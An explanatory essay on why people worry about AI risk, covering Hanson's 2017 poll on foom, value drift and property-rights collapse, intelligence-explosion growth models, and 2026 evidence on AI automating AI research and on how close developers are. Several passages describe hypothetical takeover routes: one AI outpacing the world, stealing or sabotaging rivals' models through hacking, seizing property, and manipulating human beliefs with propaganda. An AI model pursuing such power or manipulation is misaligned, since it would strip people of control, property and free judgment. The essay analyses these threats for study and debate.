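# Three motives for concern about AI risk: takeover by one AI, value drift and the collapse of property rights

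## The question Robin Hanson asked in 2017

In the field, "AI risk" means the danger that advanced artificial intelligence does lasting harm to humanity as a whole, up to extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who treat this danger as a priority disagree about how the harm would happen. On 4 August 2017 the economist Robin Hanson polled his followers on Twitter (now X) about this disagreement, asking "If AI Risk is priority now, why?" He offered three answers. "Foom: 1 AI takes over world" meant that a single system suddenly seizes power. "Value Drift: default future has bad values" meant that the future goes wrong because bad values shape it. "Collapse: property rights fail" meant that people cannot keep what they own.

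Hanson teaches at George Mason University and has written on long-term economic growth and on growth driven by machine intelligence. He ran the poll, but he had also taken part in the argument. Foom won, and two months later, in *An Outside View of AI Control* (October 2017), he described it as "the main choice of my Twitter followers in a survey". Neither that post nor the August one gives the vote shares or the number of voters, so the margin is unknown. The result is weak evidence in any case, because the voters followed a man who had been writing about foom since 2008, and the poll allowed only one answer even though a person can easily have two of these motives.

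### The post behind the poll

The dispute over foom, the idea that a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, dates from late 2008, when Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange. By 2017 Hanson thought that concern about AI had become "something of an industry" in which almost nobody still asked how likely foom was. He explained why he thought this omission mattered in his post of 3 August 2017, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, and added the poll to it the next day. Arjun Panickssery reproduces the post in the online collection *Our Future*.

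Hanson argues by analogy with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are far more powerful than individual people, and in his view smarter too, yet people keep them under control in most of the ways that matter. Whoever sets up an organisation has good reason to manage it well, because losing control would cost them their investment and expose them to liability and retaliation. Everyone else can mostly ignore how the organisation is run. No organisation has destroyed the world so far, and small ones survive beside large ones that could in principle absorb them.

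Outsiders manage this through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving an organisation's actions in advance or knowing its motives in detail. If a company starts harming people, its victims can sue the company and its owners, or take their business elsewhere. Bystanders can shun it, and their associates will think better of them for doing so. Political coalitions can shut it out and turn government policy against it. In 2017, Hanson saw people discussing AI controls such as kill switches, prior approval of an AI's actions, and motives designed in from the start. Societies mostly control organisations without such methods, and he saw no clear reason why the usual ones should stop working once an organisation runs on AI. Since nobody yet knew what advanced AI would look like, he preferred to leave most of the work until later. He repeated this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation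 with Robin Hanson* in September 2019.

Hanson allowed two exceptions. The better known is foom, in which one AI becomes stronger than the rest of the world put together. Law, competition, norms and politics work because the rest of the world together is stronger than any rogue member, so they could not restrain such an AI. Safety would then depend much more on building the system right in the first place. The other exception is a wish to control all future generations. Every generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to its successors, despite its wills and contracts, and anyone who refuses to accept this when the successors are machines has a reason to act early. Hanson thought the problem of keeping control was very hard and "not obviously worth solving". In his view, a person who neither expects foom nor wants that kind of control has little reason to make AI risk a priority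 for society today. The firms that build the systems still have every reason to monitor them.

In the October post he applied the analogy to a world in which software does nearly every job but no single system gets far ahead of the others. Failures of control in that world hurt mainly the people who relied on the system: customers who let an AI choose their dates go on bad dates, and investors in a firm with AI managers may lose their money. Advanced software would need law and property rights to restrain other software, and humans could hope that the same rules would protect them. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), also in *Our Future*, he noted that leaders of organisations already divert some value to themselves at the expense of owners and customers. Even if that loss doubled or quadrupled under AI, Hanson thought, humans would still have "a rich and growing future".

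The analogy is persuasive about one rogue system among many. It seems weaker to us for a world where most of the powerful parties are AI systems, because today both a rogue company and the courts, customers and coalitions that restrain it consist of people. Hanson answers that humans and software would share the same rules, but this helps only as long as the software has little to gain by changing them to exclude humans. He also left out much of what his critics fear by limiting the October scenario to a "mostly-peaceful" world, where technologies of production matter much more than technologies of war and theft.

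### Alignment and the three motives

All three answers in the poll bear on a technical problem that researchers call alignment. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but developers of modern AI mostly specify a goal or a measure of success and let the system learn how to reach it. They cannot reliably predict what the system will do, and they cannot yet work out its reasons from the billions of numbers inside it. Alignment means making such a system pursue the right things, which can mean either what its developers or users intend (the narrow sense) or what is good for people (the wide sense). An AI that helps a swindler empty a pensioner's bank account is aligned only in the narrow sense.

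The difference between controlling an AI and fully aligning it with human values matters for Hanson's argument because markets reward control more. A commenter on Wei Dai's reply to Hanson (described below) observed that an AI nobody can control is useless, so developers will work on control as an ordinary part of design. The commenter thought that full alignment with human values is a different and probably much harder problem. Hanson's analogy with organisations offers some reassurance about control but less about values.

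**Foom** is a rapid, local intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI ability grows rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. "Local" means that this happens inside one project while the rest of the world improves much less. In the version Hanson described, a small team finds a large improvement to the design of its AI, and the better AI helps the team find several more. The system becomes better than everyone else combined at innovating, or at stealing resources and guarding its own, and uses that advantage to become more powerful than the rest of the world together. The whole process takes between hours and months. Hanson's review *Tegmark’s Book of Foom* (2017) recounts the story that opens the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*: a small team's AI redesigns its own software four times in five hours, reads and writes like a human within three days, and over the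 following months takes over the news media, world opinion and then the world. Believing in foom requires expecting one small project to outrun all the others, not just expecting machines to be much smarter than people soon or AI to make the whole economy grow much faster. Whether one project could get that far ahead depends heavily on lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones.

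**Value drift**, in the poll's sense, means that the values guiding the future move away from those people hold now, so that the default future (the one that arrives without a special effort to prevent it) is bad by today's standards. This can happen without anyone seizing power. For example, AI systems might gradually take over teaching, management and the drafting of laws, each step with somebody's approval, until the society they run has no use for friendship, freedom or much else that people alive today care about. Hanson sees such change as something descendants have always brought, with or without AI. He has also used the term differently, in *Foom Update* (2022), to mean unpredictable change in the values of one AI as it modifies itself. Goal drift is a better name for that, because either kind of change can happen without the other, and a society's values can change even if every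 AI in it does exactly what its owner asks.

**Collapse** means the failure of property rights, the rules that let people keep and use what they own. It could happen even while the economy is booming. It matters because people whose labour is no longer worth much would have to live on their holdings, as pensioners do now. For example, most people might live on shares and rents while AI systems do the work, until those systems, or governments that depend on them, change the law and take the shares and the land. This could happen without any single AI ruling. Hanson treats secure property as the main comfort in a future without foom, but not as certain. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he wrote that older minds might retire peacefully and live off their investments, but that such hopes are "far from assured" if a decade comes to bring as much cultural change as a thousand years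 do at today's pace.

### Motives people hold and the best arguments available

Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety without being employed in the field, drafted a reply in August 2017 and published it in 2019 as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. It gives four reasons to work urgently on alignment that do not need foom:

- Property rights will probably not hold up against a large gap in ability between humans and AIs, even if the intelligence explosion is spread across the world.
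- Giving an AI the right values is an extra constraint that makes it costlier to design and to run, so if unaligned systems come first, aligned ones may never catch up.
- AIs' control of the economy may grow slowly by their clock and quickly by ours, leaving human values with a very small share of the universe even if property rights survive.
- Superintelligent AIs, meaning systems far more capable than any human, could probably bend people's beliefs and values with propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments, so a person whose property is safe may still not have a safe mind.

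The first of these is the collapse motive almost word for word. The third and fourth are close to value drift. The second concerns the order in which systems arrive, and it makes either motive more urgent.

In the comments, Wei Dai objected to Hanson's claim that foom was still "the main reason" for society to be concerned, citing people such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who did not think foom highly likely but still thought the work urgent. Hanson answered, "By 'main reason for concern' I mean best arguments", and said he was not trying to sort people by their motivations. Wei Dai replied that this had not been clear, since the same post contained a poll on "motives for AI risk concern".

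Wei Dai was right about the poll, and Hanson's reading fits the rest of the post, which is about what would justify the effort. A survey can measure which motive people hold, but it cannot settle whether foom is the best argument, because that depends on how likely foom is, how bad the alternatives are and how much early work would help. Foom's win among Hanson's followers therefore does not make it more probable. Refuting foom would not defeat the case for early work either, if people can make that case on other grounds.

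Hanson also thought the beliefs of people in the field should count for little as evidence. He argued that most researchers call for more money for their own area, so outsiders cannot make a habit of believing them. Wei Dai answered that his own work on the subject was almost entirely unpaid, and that Christiano could probably earn more in another line of work and was spending his own money on other people's alignment research. This is a fair reply to the charge of financial interest, but, as Wei Dai conceded, it does not rule out other kinds of bias.

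Later evidence on which motives people hold is patchy. In 2023 Hanson reported that foom was still the fear that most worried his Twitter followers. He also discussed a survey of AI fears in an essay that year, and a reader of its LessWrong linkpost, *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), objected that the most popular answer, which Hanson had labelled foom, also covered many scenarios in which AI advances slowly. If so, some people who chose that answer did not expect foom. The general public seems to have different worries. Travis M., in *What’s scaring people about AI?*, reported a study in which participants rated 16 concerns about AI, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. None of those was an option in Hanson's poll, though his question was narrower and addressed to people who might already regard AI risk as a priority.

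## Whether AI research can speed itself up

The argument for foom begins with the claim that once AI is good enough at AI research, progress will speed itself up. Foom also requires a second claim, that the gains will stay inside one project. The British statistician I. J. Good made the first claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual task, he reasoned, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual tasks could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky based his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson on the same idea.

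Progress may not speed up even as AI gets better at research, because each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas. If the remaining ideas get harder faster than the AI gets better, it can keep improving itself, but more and more slowly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky similarly asked what returns an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in producing more intelligence.

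### A model of the feedback loop

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth use a simple growth model to study that question in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research but the stock of computer chips then stopped growing. All further progress would have to come from software, which they define as everything except the hardware: network designs, training methods, data, and the tools that developers add to a finished model. They call runaway progress under these conditions a software intelligence explosion. Holding the stock of chips fixed makes the test stricter than reality, since companies would presumably keep buying them.

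Their toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen. Two researchers need 3 months to write six papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months to write eighteen, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months, and the total never exceeds 8 months, no matter how many doublings there are.

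The general version has a single parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research anyone has done on the software so far). The length of each doubling follows from it:

- To double efficiency once, researchers must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
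- The workforce has meanwhile doubled, because the same chips now run twice as many AI researchers. This halves the time that a given amount of work takes.
- Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. If r is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at a steady pace.

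Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next four take 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. Software becomes 32 times as efficient in just under three years, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to about 41 months. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so the next four take 16, 22, 29 and 39 months, and the same 32-fold gain takes almost ten years.

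Real software cannot become infinitely efficient in 41 months. Davidson and Eth accept that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of fixed hardware. But they see no reason for those limits to be only slightly above human ability, so an explosion, as they use the term, is a period of accelerating progress of unknown length.

Progress could be fast even with a low r, because the starting speed matters too. Davidson and Eth estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and that full automation might shorten this to a month or two. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained one could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies in 2025, and probably millions within a few years. Starting from a doubling time of one month, even r = 0.7 yields roughly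 a thirtyfold gain within a year before progress fades. With r = 3 and the same start, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than five days. Davidson and Eth also note that the start could be slower, because the first systems able to do all the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

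### How large r is

We can estimate r from human research by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort have grown in a field. Davidson and Eth rely mainly on estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data efficiency | 1.6 |
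| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last row is Davidson and Eth's rough calculation. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year, while research effort, which they estimated from American programming jobs and computer science degrees, grew by about 7% a year. They advise readers to be especially cautious about the result.

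They then adjust the figures by judgement. Combining better training methods with better prompting and faster running might double r, and including new abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Their best guess for recent years is 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, a range that includes both accelerating and slowing progress. Any one of these adjustments is large enough to change which of the two the estimate supports.

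Guive Assadi criticizes the explosion forecast but calls this the most sophisticated model of the process, and objects mainly to the data. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Assadi treats the chess estimate, the lowest in the table, as the most reliable. It uses a continuous record of the changes that programmers merged into Stockfish, a leading chess engine, whereas other estimates use distant proxies for effort, such as the number of computer science degrees. In well-measured fields outside computing, such as soybean yields, r is usually below 1, although semiconductors are an exception at 2.5 to 5. Assadi thinks it about 50% likely that r in AI has recently been above 1.

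Another problem with the computer vision figure, which Davidson and Eth acknowledge, is that it measures how efficiently developers can train a system, while the feedback loop in the toy example depends on how efficiently they can run one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, and the spread in the table, from 0.8 to 4, supports this explanation.

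### Fixed chips and fixed data

Every estimate in the table comes from a period when researchers' computing power grew each year. AI research needs both thinking and computing power ("compute") for experiments, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If a company gained a million AI researchers but no new chips, most of those researchers might have to wait to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to the scenario. Davidson and Eth add that each new scale of hardware may have made a new set of easy discoveries possible, and that no more sets would appear if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

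Data could run short in the same way. Leading models learn from text that people have put online and from examples that specialised vendors produce. An explosion lasting months would need new data faster than either source could supply it, so the AI systems would have to generate all of it themselves. Assadi points out that someone in a closed room can discover new facts about chess but not about geography. Largely because of these two limits, Assadi gives a software intelligence explosion a 5 to 10% chance, well below the even odds on r.

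According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what researchers have counted as better algorithms may be better data, and much of the rest may come from a few changes that help only when developers also use more compute. That strengthens the objection. But Epoch AI also found that some earlier analyses had underestimated the pace of software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely.

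Davidson and Eth reply to the objection about compute in several ways. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts and end the experiment as soon as the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools around a model, need few large experiments.

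Training time poses a similar problem, because a large model can take months to train. Developers can address this by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they can cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a bigger model. Davidson and Eth conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it.

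The replies are weaker when the limit is data, because even an AI that plans experiments well cannot deduce facts about the world that nobody has recorded. It is unclear how much this would hold back AI research, since much of that research is programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so produce its own training data.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

The AI company Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation inside a leading developer. In September 2026 it estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work. The estimate doesn't measure how much faster the research went, since the tasks that Claude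 leads may be the easier ones.

Other measurements show the same trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, describes a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* recounts an internal experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Even so, Anthropic wrote in June that it had not yet reached recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI builds its own successors.

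The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

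The public evidence for this is an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do.

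METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it thought that causes other than AI had probably helped to start the speed-up in late 2025. One likely example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed it to these models. A new type of model can speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it.

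Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR openly criticised the redactions, and took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. METR's benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

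- Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough total is ten times.

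Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to the estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

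A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1, because giving more tasks to AI speeds up research whatever the value of r, as long as there are tasks left to give. Anthropic's compute was not fixed either, since METR ruled out only a speedup in the growth of training compute. Davidson and Eth's model describes what happens after AI takes over all of the research, but METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon.

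### Forecasts of an explosion

METR's result surprised people who already expected AI to speed up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this leaves out anything that might slow progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but the analysis behind that finding is among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

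Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that research might be almost fully automated by the end of the year. But the last tasks may well be the hardest to automate, in which case the trend will flatten before reaching that point.

Anthropic has set its own threshold for this kind of speed-up, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. The company wrote in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by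 mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Assadi's 5 to 10% is less at odds with these forecasts than it looks, because it applies only to an explosion with fixed chips and dates from January 2026, before most of the year's evidence. Todd's date for near-full automation could also be right without an explosion, because with fixed chips even fully automated research slows down if r is below 1. Most of the evidence that would reduce the forecasters' disagreement is inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release about automated AI research, and that an extreme explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

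## Whether faster progress would leave one AI in charge

If AI research speeds itself up, many developers could share the gains. Foom requires a local explosion, in which one project pulls away from the rest, rather than a global one, in which many speed up together. Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he expects it to spread across the world.

The local explosion described in his August 2017 post requires a project to start small, make a large advance that others lack, and become better at innovation or theft than everyone else combined, all before others have time to catch up. The advance could be a new design, or reaching a size at which the system becomes far more capable than its size would suggest.

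Superiority over everyone else combined is the hardest of these to achieve, because a project can be ahead of each of its rivals and still be weaker than all of them together. It is easier for the leading developers of 2026 to reach because they are already large companies with enormous numbers of chips. An advantage too small to put a start-up ahead of the rest of the world combined might be enough for a company that already does a large share of the world's AI research.

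### How lumpy AI progress is

Hanson doubts a local explosion mainly because innovation is rarely lumpy enough. Whoever finds the next large advance may jump far ahead, but when progress comes in many small advances, rivals make some of them too and can buy or copy others. Hanson points to a large literature in which most of the value of innovation comes from small improvements, and he thinks computer science has so far followed the same pattern. He accepts some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

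Hanson and Yudkowsky interpreted the second exception differently. Yudkowsky thought that humans owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to a better brain design, and that a better design could likewise make an AI much more capable at nearly everything. Hanson thought that the change in brain design had mattered because it let people accumulate culture, a gain that could happen only once. In his view, most ability comes from accumulated knowledge, which an AI would have to gather piece by piece from many sources.

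Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, offered DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, as evidence. The program learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and was superhuman after three days. Its design was simpler than that of earlier versions, and it did not need the centuries of human knowledge about Go. A single lab had pulled ahead without needing parts from a wide market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had advanced from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing all of them, without any AI improving itself.

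Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists. Each such tool is superhuman at some tasks, but he thought the varied work of a whole economy would need complicated combinations of many tools. He also compared the program to a single large earthquake, which should not much change estimates of how big earthquakes usually are. He conceded that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

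Language models have since become further examples for Yudkowsky's side. Fairly simple designs, trained with more data and computing power, have become good at a wide range of tasks, and Yudkowsky has said that events went further in his direction than he had argued in the debate. But this supports his view of design more than his view of who gets ahead, because rivals can easily copy a simple design, and if the gains come mostly from scale, any company with enough money and chips can achieve them.

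Hanson also proposed a test based on citations, a common measure of a paper's impact, rather than on single examples. A few papers in every field collect far more citations than the rest, but most fields show nearly the same distribution once researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning were much lumpier than other research, its citations should be more unequal, and he expected that they would not be.

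The test has two weaknesses. Hanson pointed out the first a few days later. Citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, in which case every field would show the same curve however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely, and suggested that data on the value of patents would be more direct. A commenter pointed out the second weakness, using the first nuclear bomb as an example. Many small improvements went into the bomb, but the explosive yield stayed at zero until together they produced an explosion equal to about 22,000 tons of TNT. Citations could show steady progress right up to such a threshold.

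### One general system or many services

Small innovations can produce large systems. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) distinguishes lumpy innovation, where much of the progress comes in a single step, from lumpy tasks, where one system has to do a very wide range of work because splitting it up would be inefficient. Lumpy tasks would make a takeover easier, because such a system would already have most of the skills it needed.

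In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that tasks can be divided among many AI systems that each do a bounded job. He called this future "comprehensive AI services", and some of the services would develop new ones. A translation system, for example, might know a great deal about history, psychology and chemistry but only translate text, while a separate service built and trained it. AI research could still speed itself up, since AI can take over research tasks one at a time, but the improvement would happen across a network of tools and developers, and no single system would need to rewrite itself. Drexler thought developers would have little reason to build a system that did, because the network could already provide whatever such a system offered.

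His critics mostly doubted that the network could compete. Peter McCluskey, whom *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes, thought that humans would have to split a project to cure cancer into narrow goals and check each one, which might delay the cure by hours or months compared with a single agent that pursued the whole goal. Rohin Shah expected services to come first but a unified agent to eventually beat them at most tasks, because in deep learning a system trained on a whole problem usually outperforms one that people assemble from parts. A third critic objected that many complex tasks do not divide neatly, and that whatever combines the parts would need a broad understanding of the world.

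Hanson thought the critics were repeating an old mistake about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies, but most scholars today think even unregulated firms would not grow that large. A firm usually does better to buy something than to make it, unless the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract.

The critics have so far been closer to the truth about how many tasks one system would handle. The leading models of 2026 are general. Developers sell a single model that writes software, answers physics questions and does office work. Drexler's proposal allows for broad services, so these models do not refute it, but they keep tasks less separate than he was counting on. Hanson's view of competition between firms has held up better, because several companies compete hard to sell such models.

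### How a lead of a few months grows

When progress speeds up, a company that stays the same number of months behind its rival can fall much further behind in ability. Suppose one developer is L months ahead of another, and ability doubles every T months. The leader is then 2^(L/T) times as able as its rival, and this ratio rises quickly as T gets shorter.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about 4.4 months in task length. Task length is how long a person takes to do a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. It doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, and the best closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. The other rows below keep the same lag but assume shorter doubling times.

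| Time for task length to double | Doublings in 4.4 months | Leader's task length relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 0.8 | 1.7 times |
| 2.75 months | 1.6 | 3 times |
| 1.1 months | 4 | 16 times |
| 0.55 months | 8 | 256 times |

Foom requires the leader to outdo everyone else combined. Research output, unlike task length, roughly adds up across developers. Suppose the leader owns a fifth of the world's AI chips and all its rivals are four months behind. To do more AI research than the rest of the world, its software must be more than four times as efficient as theirs, which takes a lead of more than two doublings. If efficiency doubles every six months, a four-month lead makes the leader's software only 1.6 times as efficient. If it doubles every two months, the leader does as much research as everyone else combined. If it doubles every month, the leader's software is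 16 times as efficient, and it does four times as much research as all the others combined. But if the nearest rivals are only one month behind and own most of the remaining chips, even monthly doublings leave the leader with about half of its rivals' combined output.

The advantage is also temporary unless the leader uses it. Once progress slows, as it eventually must in the growth model, rivals reach the same level a few months later.

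The example assumes that the lag stays fixed, but rivals can shorten it. They can read the leader's publications, hire its staff and train their own models on the output of its released ones. Even knowing that a method works saves a rival many failed experiments. Mozilla's figures are consistent with this, since the length of the tasks that open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. But copying takes time, and if a rival needs two months to reproduce a method while the leader's ability doubles every month, the rival will have only a quarter of the leader's ability when it finishes.

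Theft is a faster way to catch up. Someone who steals the file containing a finished model catches up that day, but still needs chips to run it and will fall behind again without the leader's next discoveries. Theft can also help the leader. In Hanson's other route to power, an AI good enough at breaking into computers could take its rivals' models and research, or sabotage them.

AI developers that share suppliers tend to stay close in capability. If they all buy chips from the same manufacturers, none of them gets better hardware than the others can buy, and a manufacturer or a government can refuse to supply a company that looks dangerous. Private suppliers tend to widen the gaps between developers. When Yudkowsky asked why other labs might be unable to build AlphaGo Zero, one of his two possible explanations was that Google had designed chips that were not generally available.

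### How close the developers were in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single score. The company with the top-scoring model changed twice in about three weeks. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. The next day, Google took the lead with a new model that scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November, Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google was third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

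Google's return to the top three shows that a large jump can also help a trailing company catch up. In September, Argon scored 23 points more than Google's previous model of its class on an earlier version of the index, which brought it level with GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

No developer was ahead in everything. Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests in October, and five other models led the remaining six. In November OpenAI's new model gained five points overall but none on a separate index of coding agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's own index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Lee found that Astra trailed an Anthropic model in software engineering, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on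 software engineering*.

Estimates of the distance to open-weight models vary more:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking and computer security.
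- When Artificial Analysis replaced some of its tests in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The developer of that open model had not yet released it for download. Among models that people could download, the gap was 26 points.

The change from 3 points to 12 came from the choice of tests, since the models were largely the same. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of tests, because each test suits the period when it was designed. An old test that most models nearly pass will make them look closer than they are.

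Foom requires superiority at only one key task, so a narrow lead could matter more than these overall scores. The clearest recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Hacking is the kind of skill an AI would need for theft. But the best model at hacking can still be far weaker than the rest of the world's attackers and defenders combined, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first.

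Public rankings are an incomplete measure of how close AI developers are to each other, because they cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading developers have stronger ones they have not released. A company whose AI had begun to speed up its research dramatically might keep its best model for its own use. The rankings would then still show a close race for some time after that company had moved well ahead. Release dates add to the uncertainty, because one company may publish a model within weeks of finishing it while another tests it for months.

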